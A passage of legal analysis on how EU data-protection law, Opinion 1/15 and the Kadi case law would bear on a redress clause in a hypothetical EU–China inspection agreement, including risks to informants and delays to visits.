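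Kuner warned after Opinion 1/15 that other countries might hesitate to negotiate with the EU if its Court of Justice could later reject parts of a carefully balanced agreement. For example, China might accept a longer retention period in exchange for narrower access to project records, only for the Court to remove the provision China had gained. An early opinion from the Court would reduce this risk, but judges could still reject a French implementing law or a particular transfer years later.

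The redress clause has a more practical weakness, because complaints could expose inspections. Suppose an informant in Paris names an engineer, and the engineer asks the body for her file. A full answer could identify the informant. Even a reply that some information was being withheld would reveal to the laboratory that inspectors were interested in her. A laboratory could also encourage all 800 people to complain in the week before a visit, to delay it and to see which answers differed.

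During an open inquiry, the tribunal could limit the damage by giving every complainant the same reply, that it had examined the file and corrected any unlawful use. It would read the secret evidence itself, as the second *Kadi* judgment allows, and tell the engineer more once the inquiry had closed. Complaints would not postpone a visit unless the tribunal found an immediate danger to someone. European judges might accept this for a few months, but probably not permanently, because the engineer could never contest evidence she was not allowed to see. The agreement would therefore need to set a date by which each inquiry had to end or a judge had to approve its extension. From then on, the body would have to protect its informant by removing details from the file, at the risk that the engineer guessed who it was.
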